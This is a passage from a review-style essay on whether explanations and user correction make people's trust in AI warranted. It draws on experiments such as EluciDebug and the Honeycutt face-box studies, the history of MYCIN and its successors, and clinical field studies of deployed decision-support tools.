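A more informative test keeps the advice the same and changes the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons for the AI's recommended insulin doses in ten cases, had experts confirm that the shuffled reasons made no medical sense, and showed them to clinicians without warning them. If clinicians become just as confident with nonsensical reasons as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its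 content.

### Reported trust and pooled results

Explanations tend to go with higher reported trust. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis combined data from 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate correlation. The kind of explanation also matters. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment with 118 people who had no medical expertise. They gave counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different result, higher scores for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that highlight parts of the image.

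These results support Jamnik's claim if it is only about how much people trust AI, but they don't show that the trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues' test would help settle this by making the model better or worse and measuring whether trust rises or falls with it.

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish between an explanation, its effects on what the user thinks and feels, what she then does, and the consequences. They used this framework to organise 107 experimental studies with users. Reported trust is something the user feels, reliance is something she does, and a correct diagnosis is a consequence. An explanation can improve one of these without changing the next, as the expert-written explanations of beer reviews did.

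*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest pooled analysis on decisions, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed more promise. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

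An average over so many tasks could hide explanations that work well in particular conditions. Haag (2026) begins the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* by observing that findings are inconsistent. Differences between the experiments can explain much of this inconsistency. Explanations look helpful when the AI is much more accurate than its users, because even blind agreement then improves their decisions. They look even better when the AI makes no mistakes in the experiment, or when researchers only ask people how they feel. When people and the AI are equally accurate and some of the advice is wrong, explanations help only if they make the AI's mistakes easier to find, as in the difficult mazes.

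This also means results may change as AI improves. If a program becomes far more accurate than its users, explanations that encourage blind agreement will raise joint accuracy, but people will contribute less and less to it. People may also find the remaining mistakes hard to recognise, which would make explanations less useful for catching them.

### What short experiments miss about experts

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and involved people with no special knowledge of the task. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews and earned 5 cents for each right answer, plus a bonus for high accuracy. They risked very little by depending on the AI, so the experiments measured reliance but hardly involved trust. The maze experiments suggest that higher stakes would make people check more carefully, but working for a bonus of a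 few dollars is very different from being responsible for a patient.

Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments also found out after every answer whether it was right. A doctor may wait a week for a biopsy result, and if she accepts a wrong "benign" from the program and sends the patient home, she may never hear about the mistake. This gives her fewer chances to learn when the program fails. But she may also use it for years and learn its weaknesses better than anyone could in 13 minutes.

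Experiments with professionals have some of the same problems. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that some participants rushed through the questionnaire, and suggests that understanding a model well enough to trust it may take more time than they were willing to give. The study also used invented patients. A clinician with a real patient can look at the skin, notice distress and carry out an examination, so she can catch a wrong answer without depending on the explanation.

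## Experiments on questioning and correcting a system

A doctor may learn from an explanation that a program relied on the ruler beside a mole, but she can't do much about it unless the program accepts corrections. The argument for interaction is that people who can question and correct a system will improve its answers and have better grounds for trusting it. Experiments with people support the claim about better answers more clearly than the claim about trust.

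### Correcting a model's reasons

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, a program that shows which words led to each of its predictions and lets the user correct it. If it confuses emails about hockey with emails about baseball, for example, the user can move the misfiled messages one at a time, or change which words the program uses and how much each one counts. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* calls this exchange of explanations and corrections *explanatory debugging*.

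EluciDebug uses a simple method called naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder. For word $n$ and folder $c$, the estimate is

$$P(n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}},$$

where $F_{nc}$ is how often the word occurs in that folder, $p_{nc}$ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums cover all the words the program knows.

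As an invented example, suppose the program's vocabulary has 20 words, which occur 80 times in total in each folder. "Goalie" occurs once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. With one imaginary occurrence of each word added to each folder, the estimates for "goalie" are 2/100 and 1/100, so the word favours hockey by only two to one. If the user drags the word's bar up, raising its imaginary occurrences in hockey from 1 to 9, the hockey estimate becomes 10/108, and the word favours hockey by about nine to one. Without this correction, the program would need several more messages to make a similar change.

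Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve the program's predictions. It started with only ten filed messages, and another 1,185 were waiting. Forty participants had the full version, and the other 37 could only file messages. The F1 score in the table measures how well the finished program sorted messages, and 1 is perfect:

| Average result | Full version | Filing only |
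|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 score with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Rated helpfulness, out of 6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Participants with the full version understood the program better, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much. They showed no sign of finding the work harder. But participants who could only file messages filed almost four times as many, so they ended up with the better program when it could learn from every word. Correcting reasons is therefore most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label.

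Participants learned from the explanations which unexpected words influenced the program, but most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size, although the full version explained it for each message. In an earlier study by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* (2011), users had struggled to work out which words to adjust, so EluciDebug starts with only ten words.

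This is good evidence that ordinary people can supply useful corrections, which is an assumption behind benchmarks with simulated users. The researchers didn't measure trust, so the study provides no evidence about it. The simpler version also lacked both the explanations and the word controls, so the results don't separate the effect of seeing the system's reasons from the effect of being able to change them.

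### Control over a forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they had some control over them. According to Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, participants had to predict a student's percentile ranking. They could earn money for accuracy, and they chose between their own forecasts and the algorithm's.

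*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* presents three studies in which participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and performed better as a result. They preferred a modifiable algorithm even when the researchers severely restricted the changes.

A tight limit also protects the forecasts from bad adjustments. Suppose the algorithm misses by 17 percentile points on average, and a person forecasting alone misses by 24. If she can move each of the algorithm's forecasts by no more than 5 points, her average error can't exceed 22 points however badly she adjusts, which is still better than she would do alone.

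These studies come closer to measuring trust than a questionnaire does, because participants relied on the algorithm with their own earnings at stake. They are probably the best evidence that control makes people more willing to depend on a system. However, permission to adjust the forecasts did not improve the algorithm. The extra trust helped participants because the algorithm was already more accurate than they were. To find out whether such trust is warranted, researchers would have to offer the same control over a poor algorithm and see whether people still rejected it.

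Users can also judge identical results to be better when they have some control over the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an earlier study of a program that recommends academic papers. Users who could adjust its settings found the recommendations more relevant than users who couldn't, even though the recommendations were the same. If the first group found them more relevant only because they had adjusted the settings, any trust they gained as a result was unwarranted.

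The lack of control may matter most when an explanation reveals a fault. Kulesza and colleagues expected that people who could see a mistake but not correct it would be frustrated. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) warn that explanations can undermine trust or encourage overreliance. They studied explanations with and without a way to give feedback and asked, among other things, whether revealing a model's flaws makes people want to fix them.

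If a doctor sees that a program bases its diagnoses on rulers and has no way to stop it, she is right to trust it less. A button that accepted her correction but had no effect might restore her trust for a while, even though the program would still rely on rulers.

### When correcting lowers trust

An experiment Honeycutt and colleagues published in 2020 contradicted their expectation that people would trust a system more if it improved after they corrected it, and less if it didn't. The expectation was consistent with studies of human teams, in which people trusted leaders who considered their suggestions and distrusted those who ignored them.

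*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which 153 online participants reviewed 90 photographs with boxes drawn around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand but presented them as a program's work, and 18 of the photographs contained an error, such as a missed face or a box around something else. About half the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections after each round of 30 photographs, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. The other participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and the researchers told them that their answers would go to the research team.

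The program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest, regardless of their corrections. People who made corrections trusted the program less ($p < 0.01$) and thought it less accurate ($p < 0.01$), whether or not it improved. Making corrections accounted for about 4.9% of the variation in trust ratings and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates. For trust, this is a moderate difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

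The people who made corrections also believed that the program was learning from them, so either making corrections or holding that belief could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt and colleagues separated the two in a 2026 paper. Their 107 participants either corrected the boxes or only judged them, and in each group some believed that the program was learning and others didn't. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

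This time there was no significant effect on trust. People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of accuracy than people who only judged, but the difference narrowly missed significance (reported as $p = 0.050$). The only significant difference between the two groups was that those who corrected boxes thought the program had changed more for the worse over the session, and group membership accounted for just 3.7% of the variation in those answers. Believing that the program was learning had no detectable effect on any measure. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that correcting lowered trust, which is true of the 2020 experiment but not of this one.

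The new result doesn't refute the old one, because a test with 107 people would miss an effect as large as the one from 2020 about a third of the time. The new test also isn't fully independent, because two of its four groups consisted of participants from the 2020 experiment.

### Boxes and words

Honeycutt and colleagues suspected that people resent correcting obvious mistakes but like teaching a system their own way of thinking. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, but people can reasonably disagree about which words best identify the subject of a paragraph. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments, using a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its choice.

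The program was again right 80% of the time. The researchers had deliberately reversed how it treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that it counted these words as signs of history. Some participants gave no feedback that they thought the program would use. Others corrected the subject and rated the highlighted words, and a third group also chose better words. As before, nothing they did changed the program.

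Here are the results of all four experiments. A dash means that the paper reports no size for the effect.

| Experiment | People | Effect of correcting on trust | Effect on perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower, 4.9% of variation | Lower, 3.5% of variation |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significant, – | Not significant, – ($p = 0.050$) |
| Text, online workers, 2026 | 144 | Not significant, – ($p = 0.43$) | Not significant, – ($p = 0.39$) |
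| Text, computing students, 2026 | 94 | Not significant, – ($p = 0.23$) | Not significant, – ($p = 0.42$) |

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that subjective feedback avoids the harm done by objective corrections, though they acknowledge that they did not control subjectivity directly. The comparison is weak evidence for this conclusion because the tasks differed in much more than subjectivity. Only the text program gave reasons for its answers, and drawing a box takes different work from choosing a word.

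One group in the experiments also doesn't fit this explanation well. These participants rated the words but corrected only the subject of each passage. They were fixing objective errors, since every passage came from a history book or a computing book. If fixing such errors lowers trust, this group should have trusted the program less than the group that gave no feedback, but neither text experiment found a significant difference. Perhaps changing "history" to "computer science" is too quick to leave much of an impression.

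That possibility fits the researchers' other explanation, that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Suppose it takes 3 seconds to judge a photograph and another 9 to correct one the program got wrong. If the program gets 18 of 90 photographs wrong, someone who only judges them spends 20% of her time on the mistakes, while someone who also corrects them spends half her time on the mistakes and may overestimate how many the program makes.

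The finding that belief in learning made no difference somewhat supports this account, because it suggests that the effect comes from the work of correcting rather than from disappointment with a program that failed to learn. But the researchers never measured which errors people remembered, and they mention that people may have found the corrections a nuisance. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people do equally laborious work on the photographs the program got right, such as tracing each correct box. The difference in trust should shrink if memorable mistakes are the cause, but trust should stay low or fall further if the cause is annoyance.

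Memorable corrections can't fully explain participants' impressions of accuracy in these experiments. On average, participants in the second face experiment, including those who had corrected nothing, thought that the program had become less accurate by the last round. In both text experiments, participants thought that it had become more accurate. Its accuracy was constant in all three experiments, so people's impressions of a system can improve or worsen without any change in the system.

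### Falls in trust that are warranted

A fall in trust is a good result if people trusted the system too much before. If a system is right 80% of the time, a person whose estimate of its accuracy drops from 90% to 82% after correcting it has a more accurate view, but one whose estimate drops from 80% to 72% has a less accurate view. Honeycutt and colleagues describe the lower estimates as underestimates, but their significance tests only compare groups of participants with each other, so they don't establish which group's estimates were closer to the system's actual accuracy.

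The 2020 experiment gives a better reason to worry that users' trust is unwarranted. Participants clearly noticed whether the program had improved, and the direction of change accounted for about 40% of the variation in how they described the change. Yet those who had watched its accuracy rise to 90% did not trust it significantly more than those who had watched it fall to 70%. If trust were warranted, people deciding whether to use the program next would trust the improved version more. But every version made 18 mistakes in total, and the questionnaire asked in general terms whether the system performed reliably. Participants who took this to mean the whole session had reason to give the same answer whichever version they saw.

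The deception also complicates matters, because participants believed that the program was learning from them when it in fact ignored every correction. Someone who corrected every mistake in the first round and saw no improvement in the next would have been right to conclude that the program was bad at learning. According to the 2026 paper, earlier researchers found that people who felt their feedback had changed nothing could end up more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any.

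In real use, corrections can change how much trust a system deserves. Suppose a doctor discovers that a program uses rulers to recognise melanoma. She should immediately trust it less, even if its accuracy in tests is 99%. If retraining removes the shortcut and new tests confirm it, her trust should recover. If she still avoids the program a year later because she remembers the rulers, her distrust is unwarranted. None of these experiments can measure such a recovery, because none of the programs learned anything. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that studies with programs that do learn often can't separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of using a better program.

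Distrust can do serious harm, but only if it changes what people do. The 2020 paper cites a case in which train operators disabled automatic alarms they distrusted, and accidents increased significantly. But Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust by questionnaire and didn't give participants any decision in which they could rely on the program or ignore it.

### The order of right and wrong explanations

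Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw a system do well at first tended to rely on it too much, while people who saw early mistakes underestimated it. In explanatory interactive learning, a person might see bad explanations only early in a session or only late. If the same effect occurred during training, the quality of the corrections could depend on the order of the cases.

Dario Pesenti and colleagues tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, with 713 participants in two studies. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked the part a model had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. Some boxes missed the face completely, and others overlapped a quarter of it.

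In the first study, 359 people checked 40 photographs each. Overall, 60% of the boxes each person saw were correct, but this share rose from 40% to 80% during the session for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed constant for the third. The order made little difference to the corrections. On average, participants' boxes covered about three-quarters of the face in every group.

The order of the model's errors had a small effect on participants' agreement with it, measured as the overlap between the participant's final box and the model's. When the photograph was hard to read and the model's box was wrong, the overlap was 19% for people who had seen most of the errors early and 24% for the other two groups. Early mistakes made people slightly less willing to go along with later ones, which is a weak form of the pattern that Nourani and colleagues reported. Ratings of the model's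 accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical across the groups, at about 3.1 out of 7.

In the second study, 354 people completed two sessions, and the researchers told them that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and the groups no longer differed significantly in how much they agreed with the model or how they rated it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after an update. This would be sensible because the old model's record is a poor guide to a new one, but less so if a company announced an update that had changed very little.

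The researchers call the quality of the corrections generally satisfactory, but whether it is good enough depends on how the corrections are used. In the first study, participants covered 88% of the face in easy photographs but only 62% in hard ones. In Friedrich and colleagues' benchmarks, some training methods still worked when simulated users marked only half of a shortcut, while counterexamples lost most of their benefit. A hospital would therefore need a method that tolerates incomplete corrections, especially for difficult scans, where it most wants an expert's help.

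Almost anyone can find a blurred face, but a doctor may be much less sure which part of a scan should have influenced a diagnosis. The studies can't show whether correcting a model lowers trust, because every participant made corrections. They do suggest that the order of the cases is a comparatively minor problem.

### Asking what would happen if

A person can also test a system without changing it. A doctor who suspects that a program relies on a ruler can crop the ruler out of the photograph and run the program again. If "malignant" becomes "benign", she has a reason to distrust the answer without relying on any explanation. EluciDebug allows a limited form of this testing, in which a user can type in a word and see how many messages contain it before deciding whether to add it. Kulesza and colleagues did not test this feature separately.

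Many decision-makers would like to question a model in conversation, as they would a colleague. Conversation makes it easy to ask about the case at hand, but a fluent reply may be as unfaithful as any other explanation from a language model. Someone who gets several plausible answers may wrongly feel that she has checked the model. Running the model on an altered photograph is a better check, because the result depends on what the model does.

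*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared trust in a loan-approval game with different kinds of explanation. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation, and 4.22 when participants could ask questions and explore alternatives.

Only 15 people took part, three or four in each condition, so these figures are weaker support for interaction than they appear. Reliably detecting a medium-sized difference between four groups takes about 180 people. The paper also describes the experiment inconsistently, giving five loan cases in one place and 15 for each system in another. Sunny calls the findings exploratory, and they add little to the case for interaction.

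The design usefully gave each participant two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65% accurate because Sunny had trained it on partly random data. If questioning helps people judge a system, it should increase the difference in trust between the good model and the bad one. The averages combine the two models, so they can't show whether it did. Sunny also reports that participants were more accepting of the bad model when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. If a larger study confirmed this, it would mean that the chance to ask questions can make people comfortable with a system they should reject.

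## Case histories, surveys and field studies

Case histories can show whether professionals would choose a system for their own work and keep using it, which hour-long experiments can't. Some of the most detailed concern *expert systems*, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules supplied by experts in a narrow field. One of the best known, MYCIN, came from Stanford University and advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It contained human domain knowledge, explained itself in plain English and answered questions, and experts could correct it through a companion program, so it had a version of all four of Jamnik's ingredients. It did well in a blind test against specialists, but no hospital ever used it routinely.

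### MYCIN's rules and explanations

Each MYCIN rule leads from findings to a conclusion. In one of them, the findings are that an organism is round and gram-negative, which means that it doesn't hold a certain stain. The conclusion is that it is Neisseria, with a *certainty factor* of 0.8. This number measures how much the findings strengthen the conclusion. If they raise its probability from $P(h)$ to $P(h \mid e)$, the factor is roughly

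$$\frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}.$$

If findings raised the probability of Neisseria from 20% to 84%, their certainty factor would be 0.64/0.80 = 0.8. Weak evidence can add up. Two rules with factors of 0.1 each combine to give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, just under the 0.2 that MYCIN required to consider a conclusion further.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the developers' review of the project, concedes that these factors mixed the strength of the evidence with the risk of leaving a disease untreated. A doctor who read "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" couldn't tell whether the disease was likely or just dangerous to miss.

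MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could identify it and checked their conditions. If other rules could settle a condition, it tried them; otherwise it asked the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints part of a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection began outside hospital, a rule gives strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

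The doctor types WHY again, and the program shows that it needs the category to identify the organism. She can also ask HOW it established any fact on the list. If she asks about the oxygen, it displays another rule. If she asks about the stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question she had answered.

MYCIN answered WHY and HOW questions by searching its record of goals and rules. Each WHY question moved the explanation one step towards the final goal, and each HOW question moved it one step back towards the evidence. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion, it searched for rules that would have led there and reported what had blocked them. Miller later found that people want this kind of contrastive explanation.

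The explanations were faithful because they displayed the rules the program was using. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they grew out of a debugging command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that the same rule, translated into English, would partly justify the question the program was asking a doctor.

### Repairing a fault by conversation

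A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN needed a programmer to change it. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let an expert find and repair a fault directly. In the paper's example, MYCIN identifies E. coli and Pseudomonas as the causes of an infection. The expert replies that Pseudomonas is wrong and that two other organisms are missing.

TEIRESIAS displays the rule that produced the conclusion Pseudomonas, which applies only if the organism's category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but objects that MYCIN should have determined the category, Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then lists the rules that could have established this category and marks the condition on which each one failed. The expert finds nothing wrong with these rules, so one must be missing, and the program prompts the expert for a rule that would establish the category for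 this patient.

The expert types a rule in English. TEIRESIAS translates it incorrectly, turning each of his two lines into two conditions, and he corrects the translation. The program also shows that most similar rules include a condition on where the organism entered the body, and he accepts its suggestion to add one. When MYCIN runs the case again, its results no longer include Pseudomonas and now include both missing organisms, because the new rule supplies the category that a second rule needed.

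EluciDebug later offered people sorting their email the same exchange of explanations and corrections, but here the expert could also add knowledge that the program lacked. Davis argues that experts find it much easier to say what they know that would have prevented a particular mistake than to answer "What should I know about the patient?"

However, Davis had staged the fault by deleting an existing rule, and he played the expert himself. The example shows that the procedure can work for someone who understands the program thoroughly. The new rule was also tested only on the patient whose case prompted it, and a rule that corrects one diagnosis may cause errors in others.

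### The reasons behind the rules

The limits of MYCIN's explanations became clear when William Clancey tried to teach medical students with its rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. As Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN contained the age limit but not the reason for it, so a student who asked WHY would see only the rule.

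The reason for a rule matters most when someone has to consider an exception. A doctor who knows only the rule, and not that the drug can damage teeth, can't weigh that harm against a deadly infection that no other available drug would cure.

MYCIN couldn't explain its strategy. One rule listed "the infection is meningitis" before "the meningitis is bacterial", so the program investigated them in that order, but it had no record of why the rule's author had chosen that order. It tried competing rules in numerical order, which depended on when somebody had entered them. If a student asked why it considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer could be that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

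MYCIN's explanations were thus true of the program, as heat maps often are not, but they left out much of what a learner needs because the program itself lacked the reasons behind its rules. Clancey proposed recording three further kinds of knowledge: the strategy for ordering questions; the structure of the field, such as which diseases are types of meningitis; and the support for each rule. For example, the support for a rule linking steroids to certain bacteria in meningitis is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria normally present in the body can cause an infection.

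Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) had already built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user. At MIT, William Swartout proposed a more thorough remedy in *XPLAIN* (1983). He observed that programmers leave the reasons behind a program out of its code, so his system wrote the program itself, starting from medical facts and general principles of treatment. For example, it had the fact that low potassium makes the heart drug digitalis more dangerous, and the principle that a program should check for anything that makes a drug more dangerous and reduce the dose if it is present. The system combined the two into a step that checks potassium and recorded how it had done so. When a doctor asked why the program needed a potassium level, it could give the medical cause.

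### Getting knowledge out of experts

Swartout's method preserves the reasons people supply, but Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. The reasons they did offer came so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not steps the physicians consciously took. This is a problem for any method that depends on human domain knowledge, because experts may be right without being able to tell a machine why.

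*Major Lessons from This Work* calls acquiring knowledge the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. The team found that experts could criticise how a program handled a particular case more easily than they could state their knowledge in the abstract, which supports Jamnik's emphasis on interaction. But even with TEIRESIAS and similar tools, the team still depended on knowledge engineers, who interviewed experts and translated their answers into rules. Experts in more complex fields also seemed to have less time.

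Experts also used different concepts, and the team had no tool for reaching a consensus. Its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. That makes a rule base easier to maintain, but the user then depends on the czar's judgement as well as the experts'. Clancey later wrote that he should have labelled his printout of the rules "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" instead of "What Mycin Knows".

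MYCIN's rules also went out of date. Active work on the program ended in 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections. A faithful explanation would have shown a doctor which obsolete rule the program was applying, but she could have objected only if she knew about the new drugs. Learned models avoid much of the expert interviewing needed to write such rules, but researchers face the same problem when they ask experts to name a model's concepts or mark its wrong reasons.

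### What physicians said they wanted

The MYCIN team believed from the start that doctors would reject a program that couldn't explain itself. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) put the question to 146 physicians. They rated possible features of a computer consultant from −2, for unimportant, to +2, for important:

| The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
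| Explain its decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Learn from medical experts automatically | 0.84 |
| Simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

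Physicians rated explanation highest, and they also rated the ability to learn from experts highly. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. The ratings don't establish this, because although the physicians did not insist on perfection, nobody asked them to choose between a program that explained itself and one that made fewer mistakes. Most of them had also never used such a program, and 46% had no experience with computers at all.

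The sample was also unusual, consisting of 85 physicians who had signed up for a course on medical computing and 61 others connected with Stanford, who were 41% of those approached. The paper's warning against generalising to the whole country with certainty is sounder than its other statement, that there is no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Researchers who built computer consultants taught the course. Physicians who answered the survey again afterwards demanded more of these programs but ranked the features in the same order.

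### A good test and no users

To test MYCIN's advice, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less senior doctors and trainees, and the patients' original doctors each provided a treatment for every case. Eight outside specialists then judged the treatments without knowing that one set came from a computer:

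| Source of treatment | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Patients' original doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

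MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings and the best specialist received 50, but with only ten cases this difference means little. The result does show that MYCIN's advice was about as good as specialists' advice on cases like these. The judges saw treatments without the reasons for them, so the test measured MYCIN's trustworthiness but not how a doctor would respond to its explanations.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why the developers never held the trial they had planned on the wards. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, so few would have sought help. A doctor who did want advice had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many about laboratory results stored on another computer nearby. She couldn't enter the crucial fact until the program asked for it. When the machine was busy, a consultation could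 take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in new problems.

MYCIN's developers gave up before doctors had the chance to try its explanations, so we can't conclude that doctors found them unconvincing. The history does show that explanation and accuracy were not enough to make a program worth an hour of a doctor's day.

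The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors give chemotherapy according to written treatment plans. These plans supplied many of the rules, so the team needed fewer from experts. After studying how information moved through the clinic, the researchers replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in by hand with a similar one on a screen, where doctors could enter facts in any order. After half an hour of training, doctors could use it in 5 to 7 minutes. They could also change the recommended treatment. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981. The researchers also experimented with a version that waited for the doctor's own plan and interrupted only if it seemed much worse than the program's. Miller later defended a similar approach.

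Unlike MYCIN, ONCOCIN was used in the clinic. Its explanations can't account for this, since MYCIN also had them, but the two systems differed in subject, speed, data entry and the source of their rules.

### Tools in daily use

Hospitals now use machine-learning models that often give no reasons for their results. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

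Only the lung cancer specialists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgement. They had developed ways of interrogating a result by working out how it related to their own knowledge. The other two groups did not do this, and the tools had little influence on their decisions. This is good evidence that the lack of reasons for an AI's results is an obstacle for professionals, and that some of them overcome it. But the departments also had different tools and different tasks, so the study can't show why the lung specialists persisted.

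Two hospital systems for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, won acceptance by other means. *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a neural network at Duke University's hospital. Its developers defined the problem with the staff, built relationships with them, respected their professional discretion and kept collecting their feedback, rather than relying on making the model interpretable. Since the developers were reporting on their own project, their account is better evidence of what they did than of which part worked.

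The other system, TREWS, ran in five hospitals for two years. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one. After adjustment for how ill patients were, those with sepsis whose alert was confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered 1.85 hours sooner than other patients with sepsis. Some of that difference may exist because clinicians recognise obvious cases quickly with or without the system.

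For a separate paper, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians who used the system. The clinicians had come to trust it because they had experience with it, experts endorsed it, there was evidence that it had been validated, and its design left decisions to them. They did not need a deep understanding of machine learning to trust it. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, this trust was mostly extrinsic.

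*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether professionals notice when a deployed tool is wrong. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program that scores the risk to a child, and for a time a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of the scores. Staff were less likely to follow the program when the score on their screen was wrong, even in cases where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

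This is more encouraging than the experiment in which a biased model misled hospital clinicians. The hotline staff had the caller's account and other information about the family, so they could form their own view. They still missed some errors, and someone with only the program's output would be less likely to catch any.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a language-model tool, in 15 clinics in Nairobi. Like the later version of ONCOCIN, the tool leaves the clinician to make the plan and alerts them only when it detects a possible mistake. Over 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, as judged by independent physicians. The benefit depended on fitting the tool into the clinics' routine and encouraging staff to use it.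 OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

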